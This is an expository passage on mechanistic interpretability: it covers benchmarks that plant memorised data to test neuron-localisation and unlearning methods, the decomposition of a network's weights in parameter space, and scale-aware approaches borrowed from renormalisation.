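When two methods identify different neurons, telling which method is wrong requires knowing the right neurons. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created cases where they knew them. They took sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and taught each one to a separate copy of a language model trained on older text. In each copy, they let only the weights of a small random set of neurons in the MLP layers change, so they could count how many of those neurons a method found.

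All five methods tested did far better than chance. When the planted sentence used 0.1% of the neurons, the best method, Hard Concrete, ranked more than 80% of those neurons among its top 0.5% in three of the four models.

Their other benchmark used passages that models had memorised during pre-training. Nobody knows where these are stored, so the team switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the passage the model still recalled correctly. They also measured recall of other memorised passages, which ideally would not change. The table gives the results for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, with 0.5% of the neurons in almost every layer switched off.

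| Method | How it chooses neurons | Fall in accuracy on the target passage (points) | Fall on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimming | Learns which neurons to mask, all together | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Hard Concrete | The same, with a different penalty | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Zero-Out | Removes one neuron at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Follows the gradient as a neuron is turned up from zero | 40.8 | 3.4 |
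| Activations | Looks for strongly active neurons | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random choice | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zero-Out didn't perform best, even though it directly measures the effect of removing each neuron. Chang and colleagues infer that the effects of removing single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of removing many. The three-unit example shows how this can happen. The two methods that did best consider many neurons together.

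The chosen neurons also affected passages other than the target. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete chose lowered recall of the target by 57.7 points and of other passages by 14.7. In GPT2-XL, removing one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses, and the model tended to lose quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible together. Either the method chose too many neurons, or the model uses the same ones for related passages. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, but the shared mechanism that Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia makes the second more plausible.

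The memories were also spread over many layers. Switching off the same total number of neurons in a single layer usually did much less damage to the target. The exception was a layer close to the input, where switching them off badly damaged the other passages too.

A more recent benchmark, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), plants memories during further pre-training. The researchers mixed ordinary text with the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

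They then applied three leading methods for making a model forget chosen information. For each method, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight would show more signs of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that changed weights indiscriminately would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, one of the three, SimNPO, stopped the model from giving most of the planted details but scored only 0.515, and the other two scored no higher. A simple method given the locations of the planted weights scored 0.915.

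A model can stop giving an answer even when the weights that store it have hardly changed. In the three-unit example, training could add a fourth unit that subtracts 2 from the score for "truck". The score would fall from 3 to 1 and the network would answer "cat", but the original units would be intact, so disabling the fourth would bring "truck" back. Boglioni and colleagues tested for this by briefly retraining the edited models to answer questions about other people, then asking for the forgotten details up to 200 times. Some email addresses came back after every method, but the fewest came back after the method that used knowledge of the planted weights. That method had no such advantage over SimNPO on numerical details.

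Boglioni and colleagues argue that planting is needed because grading one localisation method against another would measure only whether the two agree. Planting avoids this circularity, but it defines the right answer by where the memory's updates went. Ordinary text in the same training could still change the other weights, and some of these might help the model retrieve the details. The team also accepts that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised. A method that does well on random planted weights could therefore have nothing so definite to find in an ordinary model.

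### Splitting the weights differently

All of these methods choose among units defined by the architecture, such as neurons and heads, but one unit may do several jobs. Suppose one computation makes two neurons output +1 and +1, and another makes them output +1 and −1. Removing either neuron damages both computations, whereas removing the direction (1, 1) affects only the first and removing (1, −1) affects only the second. A head can also change jobs during training, as the per-head learning coefficients showed.

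Sparse dictionary learning looks for such directions in a layer's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes the activations on each input as a combination of a few of them. This has helped researchers see what a network represents. But according to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the method leaves sizeable errors when reconstructing the activations and doesn't show how the weights compute one set of directions from another.

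They proposed splitting the weights themselves. Write all of the network's weights as one long vector θ, and look for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component can include small parts of many weights, in any number of layers. For example, a network might implement the fact that the sky is blue with neurons scattered over several layers, but a single vector in weight space could still describe it. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but not on others.

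Infinitely many sets of components add up to θ, so the method looks for a set in which each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. It found the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons and another whose functions were spread over several layers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the idea to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. To save memory, they split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

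W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

As in the curvature edit, each piece links an input pattern v to an output pattern u, but here the matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. If the three units in the example are neurons in one layer with the same input weights, one piece can contain the input weights of all three, with u = (1, 1, 1). That piece is necessary for the answer "truck" even though no single neuron is.

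The method requires that removing any combination of the pieces not needed for an input leave the output nearly unchanged. Removing them all at once is too weak a test. For example, two pieces might add 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the score by 5. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations and could miss rare ones like this. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and train the pieces to reduce that change.

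In their language model, the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attention to the previous token, which researchers often attribute to a single head, was spread over more than one. The team traced how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets, and changed its predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the pieces come from the weights that do the computing and the team tested them by removing them. But the method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input and, as the team notes, that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The method also doesn't sort the pieces into the four kinds of learning. A piece that the model uses on only one training passage is probably a memory, but many pieces will be harder to classify.

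### How much an explanation has to cover

Even with the right units, two researchers could explain the same network differently because they want different amounts of detail. In the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, the loss fell by about 4.47. About 52% of that drop came while the model was learning which token tends to follow which, and another 27% while it was learning common short phrases. An account based only on these statistics could therefore cover most of the improvement without mentioning induction heads.

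Few people would call that a full explanation, and the percentage of the loss it accounts for is a poor guide to what it leaves out. The stage in which the induction heads formed accounts for only 9% of the fall in loss, but during it the model gained the ability to continue a pattern it had never seen in training.

At the other extreme, an exact account would have to include every chance effect of the starting weights, the order of the batches and each mislabelled photograph. Measuring an explanation by test loss instead of training loss lets it leave out some of this detail, such as the wrong label "truck". But this doesn't determine whether it should include cases in between, such as the hairless cat, or a quotation that appears in a few dozen documents and so turns up in both training and test data.

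Researchers who claim that a component does a certain job should therefore specify the level of performance their explanation accounts for. For example, a researcher could say that an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour down to a loss of 3.5, and then check whether it also fits an earlier checkpoint with that loss. Finding further structure at a loss of 3.2 would not contradict the first claim.

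Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want a more systematic way to choose the level of detail. They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different levels of detail. Physicists replace groups of small parts with summaries, adjust the description to match, and repeat these steps to see which quantities continue to matter. For example, averaging values in groups of four cuts independent random differences in half but leaves a shared trend unchanged, so after three rounds the random differences are an eighth of their original size.

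Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the finest detail a network has learned from the finest detail an analysis tool is meant to resolve, since the two may not match. A small dictionary of activation directions might contain one for "scientist", while a larger one splits it into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Neither dictionary is simply wrong, but a tool that keeps splitting beyond what the network has learned would produce distinctions that aren't in the network. Greenspan and colleagues hope eventually to prove limits on how much the detail an analysis ignores can affect the network's output, or at least to detect when that detail is safe to ignore.

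So far this is a research programme rather than a working method. In physics, the scale is usually a distance or an energy. Greenspan and colleagues say that the right scale for a network hasn't been found yet and may combine several quantities. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. Diffusion models are their clearest example, because the amount of noise already orders the details of an image from coarse to fine.

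Memorisation would be a hard case for a method that describes a model by keeping only what matters on average. A phone number that the model has seen a few times hardly affects its average loss, so the description would leave the number out, even though someone trying to remove private data from the model would be looking for it.
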